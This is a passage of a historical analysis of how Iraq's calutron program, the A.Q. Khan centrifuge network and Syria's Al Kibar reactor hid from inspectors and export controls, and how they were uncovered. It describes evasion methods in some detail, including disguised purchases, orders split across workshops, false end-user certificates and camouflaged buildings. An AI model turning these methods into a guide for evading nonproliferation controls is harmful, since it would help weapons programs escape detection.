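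Western experts considered calutrons obsolete. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error, shared by governments, the IAEA and independent specialists. Even after inspectors began to find the evidence, some specialists could hardly believe that Iraq had committed so much to such an unpromising method. They were thinking of the machines of 1945, which needed huge staffs and wasted a lot of uranium. Iraq accepted the waste and used modern computers and controls to improve the machines' performance. Thorne points out that the process was obsolete only for a country that cared about the cost.

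Iraq compared enrichment methods in 1981, and the reasons for its choice, as Albright summarizes them, largely explain why nobody noticed. Scientists had described the chosen process in published papers, the main equipment was not on international export control lists, and Iraqi workshops could make the prototypes themselves. Iraq also considered gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, but that would have meant buying controlled goods. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they turned away from it partly because the orders would have attracted attention.

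The magnets needed iron cores too large for Iraq to cast. Its state electricity company ordered them from Europe as crude castings, in shapes chosen to look harmless, and Iraqi factories finished them. Customs officers were watching for specialized nuclear equipment, not crude iron castings for a power company. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantity of ordinary parts that Iraq bought should have made intelligence agencies suspicious. Noticing it would have required adding up purchases that each looked harmless, and no inspectorate was responsible for doing that.

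Iraq also designed its enrichment plants to avoid detection. In 1987 it hired a Yugoslav firm to build an industrial plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The plant needed enormous amounts of electricity, so Iraq buried the power lines to hide this. It left out the air defenses and rings of fences that would have made the site look important from above, although the whole surrounding area was closed to anyone outside the military. Filters in the chemical buildings would have kept particles from escaping. Iraqi builders then copied the plans and built a second plant at Ash Sharqat, far to the north, without foreign contractors. Albright thinks Iraq built the second plant so that one would survive if somebody found and destroyed the other.

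The United States leaned toward Iraq in its war with Iran, and many at the IAEA were annoyed with Israel over the Osirak raid. Davis and Kay suggest that these political factors may also have made it easier for Iraq to escape scrutiny, but they do not document any suppressed warnings.

### A large program with little to show

Davis and Kay estimated in 1992 that the whole nuclear program had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its staff and equipment between 1981 and 1991 might have been worth $5 to $10 billion. These numbers are rough. They put the cost of Tarmiya alone at $2 to $3 billion, while an Iraqi document that inspectors seized gives about $165 million for its buildings and power supply. The lower figure excludes machines and staff, but that still leaves much of the gap unexplained. Albright says only that enrichment cost more than $1 billion, and he thinks only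 a few hundred people were crucial to the work.

Despite this effort, Iraq enriched very little uranium. The machines at Tuwaitha made about 640 grams with an average of 7 percent uranium-235, and those at Tarmiya made about 685 grams at around 4 percent. Together these contained about 73 grams of uranium-235, roughly a thousandth of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Iraq enriched only 7 grams above 20 percent. Hamza told Albright that scientists made this batch in 1989 as a trick to quiet complaints that Jaffar's program was running late.

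The program was behind schedule. Iraq had planned 90 machines for Tarmiya and had installed eight when the bombing began in January 1991. In their best month, those eight produced about 5 percent of their design output because parts kept breaking down. The buildings at Ash Sharqat were 80 to 90 percent finished but contained no machines.

Later estimates have tended to put Iraq further from a bomb. Davis and Kay estimated that it was 18 to 30 months from having enough material. Albright later concluded from the monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized that Tarmiya, using natural uranium, could not have made its first 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium before mid-1993 and would probably have taken at least a year or two more. Early inspectors had assumed that the machines would work as designed, and Jaffar encouraged them to think so. They also misunderstood his statement that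 some machines had an "availability" of 35 percent. They thought it meant that the machines ran at full output 35 percent of the time, but in Iraqi usage it was the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected.

Iraq also worked on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. German engineers sold Iraq secret drawings and components. The centrifuge group had its own site at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, which Iraq kept hidden much longer than Tarmiya.

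### The plan to take the inspected fuel

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its enrichment plants were years from producing anything useful. But it already had highly enriched uranium in the French and Soviet fuel for its research reactors. By the Wisconsin Project's count, the fuel held about 41 kilograms of uranium-235, well over one significant quantity, and inspectors checked it regularly. In mid-August, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to extract the uranium and build a bomb from it within six months.

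The scheme depended on the timing of inspections. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraqi officials later admitted that they had intended to divert the fuel after the IAEA's routine visit in November 1990, which ended with the announcement that everything was accounted for. By December Iraq had installed a chemical plant at Tuwaitha to process the fuel, and it hoped to recover 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in two or three months. If inspectors had kept to two visits a year, they would have returned around May 1991 and found the fuel gone.

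That gap was far longer than the IAEA's detection goals allow for such fuel, but the next visit might still have come before Iraq had a bomb. The work was months behind schedule when the bombing of January 1991 stopped it, and Albright judges that Iraq was unlikely to have had an explosive device before the summer or the end of 1991. Iraqi scientists estimated that they could not have assembled one before the end of 1992, according to *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists page based on IAEA reports. So inspectors would probably have discovered the theft while there was still some time to respond. But the Security Council had already imposed sanctions on Iraq and a large army was gathering against it, so Saddam had less to fear from discovery than a government in ordinary times would have.

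### What outsiders knew before 1991

Western governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb. When the IAEA assembled its first team in April 1991, national intelligence services told the team to look for an enrichment program based on centrifuges. Iraq had one, but its larger enrichment program used different machines.

Gsponer had warned about electromagnetic separation, and mentioned Iraq, in a 1980 paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Geneva. He failed to interest the disarmament community, and he stopped speaking about it in public after experts told him it could be dangerous for him and his former colleagues. His evidence was thin. It came from an Iraqi engineer's single visit to an open laboratory, where, according to the physicist who met him, the engineer learned nothing that scientists had not already published. West Germany also became suspicious. About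 20 Iraqis attended courses at a German company that built centrifuge plants, and they later said they had slipped into closed areas and copied the layout of the pipes. The company cancelled a second round of courses in 1990 because the government was worried.

American planners knew about many of the program's supporting factories and bombed most of them during the war. They misjudged Tarmiya, which they thought might make centrifuges or missiles. A plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to carry equipment out. The planners concluded that the building mattered. They ordered large air raids on Tarmiya and on the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat, still without knowing what the plants were for.

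### What the 1991 inspectors could do

Security Council resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, which set the ceasefire terms, required Iraq to declare all its weapons of mass destruction and the means to make them, and to let inspectors find and destroy them. The IAEA set up an Action Team for the nuclear part, and a new UN Special Commission handled biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles. Their inspectors had powers that no IAEA inspector had held before.

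| | Ordinary inspectors in the 1980s | Inspectors in Iraq from 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Agreed points at declared facilities | Any site in Iraq |
| Notice | Usually one day to one week | None, if they chose |
| Movement | No power over traffic | Could order a halt to all traffic in and out of a site |
| Intelligence | IAEA policy was not to use it | Member states supplied tips from agents and aerial photographs |
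| People and papers | Accounting records for declared material | Any person and any document |
| Illegal equipment | Could only report it | Could have it destroyed or removed |

The teams now also included specialists in enrichment and bomb design, lent by the five nuclear weapons states. These specialists could recognize equipment that ordinary inspectors, who knew about reactors and fuel, would never have seen.

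The inspectors had these rights on paper, but Iraqi security forces controlled the ground and the inspectors had no armed UN escort. They got in by arguing at the gate, taking risks, and calling on the Security Council, which could keep sanctions in place or take harsher action.

### The declaration and the convoy

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April, denied that it had any material usable in nuclear weapons, although the IAEA had been counting its highly enriched fuel for years. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* recounts that a second declaration, nine days later, listed material the agency already knew about, along with 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium processing plant at Al Qaim. It did not identify Tarmiya or Ash Sharqat as enrichment plants, and it omitted the centrifuge sites and Al Atheer, the main site for weapons development.

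The first inspectors arrived in mid-May. They quickly found the reactor fuel, because the Iraqis willingly showed them the farmland pits where they had buried some of it after moving it out of Tuwaitha during the bombing. But the inspectors could not find the enrichment program. Somebody had stripped the equipment from the ruined buildings, wrecked some of them further, and spread rubble from elsewhere over the traces. Iraq said that the plant at Tarmiya made transformers, but the inspectors noticed that the site had needed a huge electrical supply and had rows of identical power cabinets, neither of which made sense for a transformer factory.

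Two pieces of evidence then showed what Tarmiya was for. During that first visit, a man fled Iraq and said he was an electrical engineer from a huge electromagnetic separation project. Right after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. Veterans of the American wartime calutron program studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be parts of magnets. The defector's testimony made the photographs much easier to interpret, and the photographs gave inspectors objects to look for.

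The second team was looking for the discs when, on 23 June, it was refused entry to a military site at Abu Ghraib. The inspectors could photograph boxes through the fence, and they heard heavy machinery starting up inside. When Iraq let them in three days later, the site was empty. Until then, the teams had given at least six hours' notice of every visit, which each time had been enough for Iraq to move things or refuse entry.

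On 28 June the inspectors arrived without notice at a military transport base near Fallujah. Davis and Kay, who were there, believe it was the first no-notice visit in the history of on-site inspection. Guards refused to let the team in but let some members climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks driving out of the back of the base into the desert. Other members raced about 30 kilometers around the base and caught up with the trucks. The drivers had left in such a hurry that much of the equipment was uncovered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots and searched the photographers, who kept their film.

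The convoy photographs ended a detection lag of more than nine years, counting from the formal decision in late 1981. Any government could examine them, so they proved the violation in a way that a defector's word could not. Iraq tried once more to deceive the inspectors by assembling a different convoy, and they spent two days documenting that the photographed equipment was not on it.

Under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq declared on 7 July three methods of enrichment, the plutonium work, and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It still maintained that it had complied with the treaty. On 18 July the IAEA's Board found that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's record of a later debate, Australia's delegate called this the first such case in the treaty's history.

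### Four days in a parking lot

Iraq now admitted to enriching uranium but denied that it wanted a weapon. Inspectors needed documents but had found almost none, because Iraq had kept moving the program's papers since the inspections started. In September Kay led a team of 45 to Baghdad to look for them, using intelligence tips.

On 23 September the team entered a design center at dawn and found reports on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back by force and kept them for about six hours. They later said they had used the time to remove the documents of the group that worked on the bomb itself, but the inspectors had held on to a few. The next day the team found the program's personnel and purchasing records in buildings opposite the hotels where inspectors had been staying for months.

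Iraqi forces held the inspectors in the parking lot for four days. Some inspectors had hidden papers and computer disks in their clothes. Others read documents over the phone to headquarters, so that seizing the originals would no longer help Iraq. The standoff was televised worldwide, and the two sides eventually agreed that both could copy the papers. About 70,000 pages went to Vienna. They included a progress report that described work on the components of a bomb, and in October Iraq admitted to weapons research and to the purpose of Al Atheer.

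Iraq made most of its 1991 admissions after inspectors already had proof. Its later, fuller declarations are therefore more believable where they agree with captured papers, but there is little reason to trust the parts that no captured papers cover.

### Hussein Kamel's departure

In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, left Iraq. He had supervised all the secret weapons programs in the late 1980s. Iraq expected him to talk and hurried to disclose information before he did. It gave the IAEA more than half a million pages, 17 tonnes of special steel for centrifuges, and new details of the bomb design and the centrifuge work. That month it also admitted to having made germ weapons, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

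The most startling disclosure was Iraq's 1990 plan to take the reactor fuel, uranium that the IAEA had been counting before the war. Inspectors had not known about the plan, despite spending four years in Iraq with the strongest powers any inspectorate had ever held. They had already shipped the uranium out of the country, so the threat was over.

Baute argues that the inspectors had broadly uncovered the program well before Kamel left, through surprise visits, analysis of dust samples and study of Iraq's purchases. He is right about the plants and the enrichment methods, and most of the illegal equipment had been destroyed by early 1994. The parts that stayed hidden longest were the work at a site that Iraq had never named as its centrifuge center and a decision that Iraq had barely begun to carry out when the bombs fell, which left much less to photograph than 50-ton magnets did.

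Iraq continued to contest the story, claiming that Kamel had hidden things on his own, without the government's knowledge. When inspectors asked about the role of its intelligence service, Iraq denied that there had been one until they produced copies of its own papers, according to a United Nations briefing (1997).

By 1998 the IAEA had what it called a technically coherent picture of Iraq's old program, and saw no sign that Iraq could still make weapons material in any useful quantity. It warned that finding no sign of banned work did not prove there was none, since its picture could be missing a duplicate plant entirely. After the 2003 invasion toppled the government, an American-led team searched the country and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program after 1991.

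## The A.Q. Khan network's trade in centrifuges

After Hussein Kamel left Iraq in 1995, UN inspectors recovered papers that included a one-page Iraqi intelligence memo dated 6 October 1990. It summarized an offer from a middleman who claimed to represent A.Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment program. According to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006), Khan was prepared to sell Iraq a bomb design, help it enrich uranium, and buy whatever else it needed in Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. Iraq's bomb scientists suspected a trap and asked for a sample first. The Gulf War began about three months later, and the scientists told inspectors that no sample ever came. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer.

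Khan had already sold centrifuge designs to Iran by then, and he later supplied North Korea and Libya. Iraq's main enrichment effort had been hard to notice partly because Iraqi workshops made much of the equipment. Libya imported nearly everything, which should have given customs officers and intelligence services much more to find.

### From buyer to seller

Khan studied in Europe and worked for a company helping to build an enrichment plant in the Netherlands. By 1976 he had obtained Dutch and German centrifuge designs and taken them to Pakistan, according to the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a British inquiry known as the Butler Review. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan wanted one too. Pakistani industry could not make the necessary parts, so Khan assembled a group of European engineers, dealers and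 companies who would supply them discreetly. His laboratory eventually enriched enough uranium for Pakistan's first nuclear test in 1998.

Pakistan's first production centrifuge, the P-1, had an aluminum rotor. Its successor, the P-2, had a stronger steel rotor that spun faster and enriched more uranium. As Pakistan switched to the P-2, Khan began to sell the surplus P-1 machines. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) reports that inspectors later found a P-1 casing in Libya that had been in service in the supplier's country until 1987.

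Khan also had suppliers who wanted more business and already knew how to fill orders without attracting attention. Albright and Hinderstein think he wanted to make money and get work for these suppliers, but also resented Western control of nuclear technology and wanted to help other Muslim countries. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues published journal articles with centrifuge details that Western governments kept secret. The articles may have served as advertising.

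One partner, Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, was a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had taken over his family's trading company in 1985 and sold air conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. He became the chief organizer of the sales abroad. Much of what outsiders know about these sales comes from a report on his questioning by Malaysian police (Inspector General of Police, 2004). Tahir was describing crimes he had taken part in, so his account is most useful where shipping papers or customers' statements support it.

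### Iran, North Korea and Libya

The first known sale was to Iran in 1987, while it was at war with Iraq. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, relaying a *Washington Post* investigation, reported that Iranian officials met Khan's associates in an office in Dubai. Iran did not show the IAEA the written offer, a single handwritten page, until January 2005. According to the IAEA (2005), the offer included a dismantled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines, and equipment for casting uranium. Iran says it bought only some of this and declined the items related to weapons.

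A second deal followed between about 1993 and 1995. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*, Iranian officials told the IAEA they learned in 1994 that a company outside Iran's atomic energy organization had been offered 500 sets of P-1 parts. Tahir told police that he sent two containers of used centrifuges from Dubai on an Iranian ship in 1994 or 1995. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, in UAE dirhams, delivered in two briefcases. Five hundred P-1s could enrich only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year, but an order that size suggests that Iran had settled on a design to copy. Iran received drawings of the P-2 by 1996 and later built large enrichment plants.

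Much less is known about North Korea. Khan traveled there, and North Koreans visited his laboratory until at least 2001. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), Albright and Hinderstein judge that North Korea received at least designs, a few sample machines and lists of suppliers. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, put the number of machines at nearly two dozen in his 2006 memoir, though he was defending his own government's record. According to the Butler Review, North Korea admitted to a secret enrichment program when American officials confronted it, but later denied having one.

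Libya placed the largest order. It had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1970s, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1980. IAEA inspectors visited its Soviet-built research reactor near Tripoli, where Libyan scientists secretly irradiated small uranium samples and separated a tiny amount of plutonium, much as Iraq did. In 1982 Libya asked the IAEA for technical help in producing uranium fluorides, which are needed for enrichment. The agency didn't provide that help, but it ran a small training project in fluoride chemistry in 1985.

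The fullest account of Libya's dealings with Khan is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Khan first offered centrifuges to a Libyan official in January 1984, and Libya declined because it lacked trained people. Around 1990 Libya agreed to buy P-1 technology, received drawings and some parts, and decided it had overpaid. A UN embargo in 1992 left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the agency that they had seen and received some of this equipment, so the network apparently filled Iran's order with equipment meant for Libya.

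Libya resumed contact in 1995. It received 20 assembled P-1s and parts for 200 more in 1997, and two P-2s in September 2000. It then ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the order to 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that a plant with this many machines could have made enough uranium for more than 10 bombs a year. Libya also asked for 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, and received about 2 tonnes. It bought a workshop for making centrifuge parts, and in late 2001 or early 2002 it received plans for a nuclear weapon. The agency obtained detailed records of Libya's payments but did not publish a total.

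Libya described its program to the IAEA in December 2003 and promised full openness, but in its four-page history it dated its first dealings with Khan to 1995. The agency learned of earlier contacts in 2007 from members of the network, and Libya then confirmed them.

### How the parts got past export controls

Libya's order for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges required about a million parts, since each machine has roughly 100 different components. The network divided the work among about half a dozen workshops in several regions, choosing each for the kind of part it could make. A workshop in Malaysia produced stationary aluminum pieces. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and magnets from components imported from Europe and elsewhere. A South African company, Tradefin Engineering, built the equipment for feeding gas into the machines and drawing it out. The IAEA eventually listed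 13 countries whose companies or individuals had made or shipped something for the order.

This arrangement defeated controls that looked at one export at a time. Many of the parts, such as pump housings and aluminum rings, were dual-use. Malaysia's nuclear regulators studied photographs of parts made in the Malaysian workshop and said they could not be certain the parts came from a centrifuge without seeing much more of the assembly. Some of the machine tools for Libya's workshop were not on the control lists, but they were good enough because the network also supplied manufacturing instructions.

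Splitting up the order also kept many participants from knowing what they were making. Malaysian police found that some suppliers thought the parts were for oil drilling or water treatment equipment. Others understood the purpose, including Johan Meyer of Tradefin, who admitted to South African prosecutors that he knew his equipment was for an enrichment plant.

Workshops sent their products to Dubai with false end-user certificates, documents meant to identify the user of the goods to the exporting government. The network repackaged the goods there and shipped them on to customers, so the first country's export records listed an apparently ordinary trading company as the final recipient. Smugglers of AI chips have used false end users in a similar way. Small quantities of uranium compounds that Libya bought for its laboratories in 2002 arrived in bottles labeled as non-nuclear chemicals.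 Officials in the supposed supplier's country told the IAEA that the labels were false.

Countries with weak rules were only partly to blame. Malaysian police pointed out that most of the middlemen were Europeans, from countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had stronger laws. The police had a reason to shift the blame, but Albright and Hinderstein also found that the network recruited suppliers in member countries. Tahir named German, Swiss, British and Turkish partners, some of whom had worked with Khan since the 1980s. In Malaysia, they could manufacture without asking a European government for a license.

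### From Shah Alam to the *BBC China*

The Malaysian workshop belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, which had about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. In 2001 Tahir offered it a contract for what he said were petroleum and gas components for Dubai. SCOPE's parent company served the oil industry, so the network's cover story made the order seem normal.

Tahir sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to set up production. Tinner's father, Friedrich, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminum from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, and the purchase raised no alarm because export controls did not cover the aluminum. Urs Tinner collected his drawings whenever a part was finished and erased the files from the factory's computers. The staff believed his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets.

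SCOPE sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The contract was worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million at the time). The consignee was Aryash Trading Company, though one delivery note named a different Dubai firm and Tinner had the goods sent to a third. Police found no document at the factory that mentioned Libya.

Tahir then sent some of the parts toward Libya on the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship. British and American intelligence services had tracked the goods and arranged with German and Italian authorities to divert the ship to Taranto, in southern Italy, where officials searched it on 4 October 2003 and seized five containers. The Malaysian police inventory totals 25,442 parts. Despite the repackaging in Dubai, the wooden boxes still carried SCOPE's logo, which led investigators back to the factory.

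The search missed some of the cargo. Another container of P-2 parts reached Libya in March 2004, after Libya had given up the program, and Libya reported the container to the IAEA. Tahir claimed that a Turkish supplier's consignment on board went through untouched, and that he sent another shipment of electrical equipment two weeks after the seizure.

The police cleared SCOPE's management of knowing what the parts were for and concluded that the company had broken no law, because Malaysia did not control such parts. The Taipei Times (2008) notes that Prime Minister Abdullah's son had a stake in SCOPE's parent group. That is a reason to read the police findings carefully, though the evidence that Tahir and Tinner deceived the staff is fairly detailed.

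### What the intelligence services knew

Dutch authorities had a chance to stop Khan at the beginning. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA asked the Netherlands not to detain Khan in 1975, and again in 1986, because it wanted to follow him. This is one politician's recollection, given 30 years after the first request. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

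American and other intelligence agencies watched Khan's purchases from the late 1970s. By the early 1990s they suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran with centrifuges, and by 1995 the IAEA had the memo about the offer to Iraq. In the late 1990s the intelligence agencies also had signs of sales to North Korea. The United States sometimes confronted Pakistan, which denied everything, but was unwilling or unable to show enough evidence to change Pakistan's answer. It also did not want to damage its other dealings with Pakistan.

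Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret reports for ministers, gave a clearer picture of the network from 2000 onward. The table compares its main judgments, as reported in the Butler Review, with what Libya later told the IAEA it had received.

| Date | What British intelligence had concluded | What had reached Libya |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | Someone linked to Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya | 20 assembled P-1s and parts for 200 more |
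| September 2000 | The network was expanding to mass-produce parts | Two P-2s and two small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride |
| 2001 to March 2002 | Khan had moved his base to Dubai and set up production in Malaysia | A large cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, workshop machinery, and the weapon plans |
| July 2002 | The network was central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons program | The first cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), still incomplete, which Libya had decided in April to move for security |
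| January 2003 | Libya might be making worrying progress | P-2 parts, arriving in large quantities since December |

The committee credits years of joint work by British and American agencies, and some luck, but does not identify the sources. Urs Tinner told Swiss television in 2009 that he had passed information to American intelligence, including a warning about the shipment to Libya. James Lawler, a former CIA officer, has said publicly that he led the team that infiltrated the network. Both men have an interest in presenting themselves as central to a success, and their accounts are harder to check because the Swiss government destroyed many of the files in the Tinner case. Tinner left SCOPE the month of the seizure, taking a computer's hard disk and his personnel file. Malaysian police thought he was covering his tracks, but an informer might also have taken them.

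### Libya gives up the program and Khan confesses

British and American officials used the seized parts to confront Libya while it was still deciding whether to admit everything. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was abandoning its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. The seizure was only one cause. Muammar Qadhafi had been trying to repair relations with the West since the late 1990s because he wanted investment, and the Butler committee thought the invasion of Iraq had probably sped up a process already under way.

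The IAEA started its investigation after Libya's announcement, so its inspectors confirmed the program but did not discover it. They found enriched uranium on some of the centrifuge equipment through environmental sampling, which means collecting dust, soil or water and analyzing it for particles that reveal nuclear work. Libya said the equipment was already contaminated when it was imported. Pakistan at first took its own samples and shared only the results, but in May 2005 it gave the agency some centrifuge parts to test. Tests of these parts and further samples supported Libya's explanation.

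Pakistan was slower to act against Khan, whom most Pakistanis regarded as a national hero. US Secretary of State Colin Powell later recalled telling Musharraf in early 2004 that Washington would soon make its information public and that he needed to deal with Khan first. On 4 February 2004 Khan apologized on national television and said the activities had been "inevitably initiated at my behest". He received a conditional pardon and remained under house arrest.

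Prosecutors elsewhere made uneven progress, partly because a country's investigators often did not know what other countries had found out about its citizens. South Africa, Germany and Switzerland arrested several of the middlemen. Malaysia detained Tahir without announcing charges and released him in 2008.

### The choice to keep watching

The Butler committee says that governments deferred action until 2003 so that intelligence agencies could learn the full extent of the network, including what Khan was supplying to other countries. If they had seized the first shipment they found in 2000, they would probably have caught a few machines and warned the rest of the network. By waiting, they identified more middlemen and the banks and shipping companies the network used, and they traced the supply chain from Malaysia to Libya. The information also helped after Libya's announcement. According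 to a British parliamentary committee quoted in the Butler Review, Libyan officials tried to hold some things back but failed because the visitors already knew so much.

The delay allowed Libya to collect most of the items in the table. The centrifuge parts did little harm because the P-2 parts were still in their boxes, no rotors had arrived, and the United States removed all the equipment in early 2004. But the agencies could not have known in 2000 that Libya would give it up voluntarily. If Qadhafi had refused, Libya would have kept the parts while still looking for the missing rotors.

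The spread of weapon plans was a more serious consequence of waiting. In July 2002 the British government feared that Khan might pass on such designs, but by Libya's account he had already done so several months earlier. Even well-placed observers had apparently missed the most dangerous delivery, or learned of it too late to stop it. Libya handed its paper copies to the IAEA, but the agency found that members of the network had much of their sensitive information in electronic form, including material on weapon design. Some of their weapon documents were more up to date than a related one found in Iran. Nobody can establish how many copies exist, so the full harm caused by waiting remains unknown.

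The inquiry's favorable verdict also covers a narrow period and a selected set of cases. The committee acknowledged that it could discuss these cases openly because intelligence had helped expose them, which made them likely to be success stories. The argument for watching the network before acting applies to about 2000 to 2003, when agencies planned to gather information and then act. It does not cover the previous decade, when Iran received its centrifuges and Western governments had suspicions but did little about them. Albright and Hinderstein doubt that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network's help.

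### How much Pakistan's government knew

Khan said in 2004 that he had acted alone, and Pakistan's government has maintained this. The Libyan order gives the claim some support. By 2002 Khan was running the network from outside Pakistan, and most of the P-2 parts came from foreign workshops whose owners were paid to supply a private business. The handwritten notes among the weapon papers include jibes at a rival Pakistani program, which suggests that Khan's laboratory had its own copies of state secrets and operated with considerable independence.

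The other sales are harder to explain without official help or at least official neglect. The used centrifuges sold to Iran came from Pakistan's own weapons program. Tahir said Khan told him that centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya, the uranium on a Pakistani airline. Somebody had to release these goods from a heavily guarded laboratory and load them onto planes. A few officers or officials could have authorized the flights without telling the cabinet, and Khan's prestige may have discouraged questions.

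Pakistan's leaders are more likely to have known about Khan's dealings with North Korea than with any other customer. The two governments had military dealings, and Pakistan's Ghauri missile is almost identical to a North Korean one. Pakistan says the North Koreans visited Khan's laboratory to cooperate on conventional weapons. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession, saying he had made it under pressure, and claimed that the army had known about a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. His two accounts are incompatible, and each suited his position when he gave it.

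Pakistan allowed the IAEA to send Khan written questions but never let outsiders interview him, and by 2006 it had prosecuted none of the Pakistanis it had detained. As a result, no one could test his confession against the laboratory's records or his colleagues' testimony. The government may have been hiding its own involvement or protecting a weapons program that still depended on foreign suppliers. Khan died in 2021 without giving investigators a full account.

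## Syria's Al Kibar reactor and the parts found in 2026

Libya's announcement in December 2003 embarrassed Israel's intelligence services, which by their own later accounts had known far too little about Libya's nuclear program. Their analysts reread old reports on other governments in the region, and some contacts between Syrian and North Korean officials now looked more important. By then, Syria had spent about two years building a secret reactor in the desert near the city of Deir ez-Zor. Western officials call the site Al Kibar, and the IAEA calls it Dair Alzour.

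Syria joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its only declared reactor, a 30-kilowatt Chinese-built research reactor near Damascus. Al Kibar would have been about 800 times as powerful if it matched the North Korean reactor type that outside experts compare it with. Syria had also accepted the stricter reporting rule of 1992, which required it to tell the agency about a new reactor as soon as it decided to build one, so it was in breach before construction began.

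### A plain box near the Euphrates

Much of what outsiders know about the construction comes from a briefing that senior American intelligence officials gave on 24 April 2008. They said that Syria and North Korea had probably begun nuclear cooperation as early as 1997 and that construction started in 2001. The reactor was gas-cooled, with a core of graphite blocks, like the one at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center. This kind of reactor runs on natural uranium, so Syria didn't need to enrich fuel or order centrifuges. The Syrian reactor would have made roughly enough plutonium for one bomb a year, which a separate reprocessing plant would have had to extract from the used fuel.

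Analysts knew the outline of the Yongbyon reactor well from years of satellite pictures, and IAEA inspectors had worked there, so an undisguised copy would have been easy to recognize. According to the American officials, Syrian workers hid the reactor hall's distinctive shape behind thin outer walls and a false roof, which made it look like a plain box. Part of the structure was underground, so the building also looked too low for a reactor. It stood in a dry side valley that few people had any reason to visit.

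Cooling posed a second problem, because the Yongbyon reactor had a cooling tower that was easy to spot from above. Al Kibar was designed to use river water instead. Pipes ran underground between the building and the Euphrates, leaving only a pumping station visible on the bank. The reactor never ran, so unlike a working data center, it gave off no heat for a satellite to detect.

Albright and his colleague Paul Brannan studied the site in 2008 and were surprised to see no air defenses, rings of fences or overhead power lines. Iraq had left out the same things at Tarmiya to keep the plant from looking important.

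Syria had to buy some materials abroad. The IAEA later asked about its efforts to obtain pumps, graphite and barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria answered that the pumps were for water purification, the graphite for the steel industry and the barite for radiation therapy centers, all of which are real uses of these materials.

Most accounts of how Syria kept its own people quiet are Israeli. The journalist Ronen Bergman wrote in 2018 that General Muhammad Suleiman, an adviser to President Bashar al-Assad, ran the project outside the normal ministries and chain of command. Couriers carried messages on paper, so foreign services had no phone calls or emails to intercept. Bergman relied heavily on Israeli intelligence officers, who had an interest in making their target sound difficult, and the details are hard to check from outside.

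Syria's Atomic Energy Commission meanwhile carried on its declared work and dealt with the IAEA as usual. But at least one person in the declared program, the commission's director, Ibrahim Othman, knew about Al Kibar. He kept photographs of it, according to published accounts of how Israel learned about the reactor.

### The photographs from Othman's computer

By 2006 American intelligence had suspected for some time that North Koreans were working on a nuclear project in eastern Syria. Analysts had spotted the building in satellite images, but Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA at the time, later wrote that the agency had listed it as a facility of unknown purpose.

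In March 2007 Israeli agents copied the contents of Othman's computer. David Makovsky, an American researcher who interviewed officials from both countries, reported in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that they did it at Othman's home in Vienna, where the IAEA has its headquarters. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* had earlier placed the break-in at a London hotel in late 2006. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but according to both, a Syrian official's computer held color photographs taken inside and around the building.

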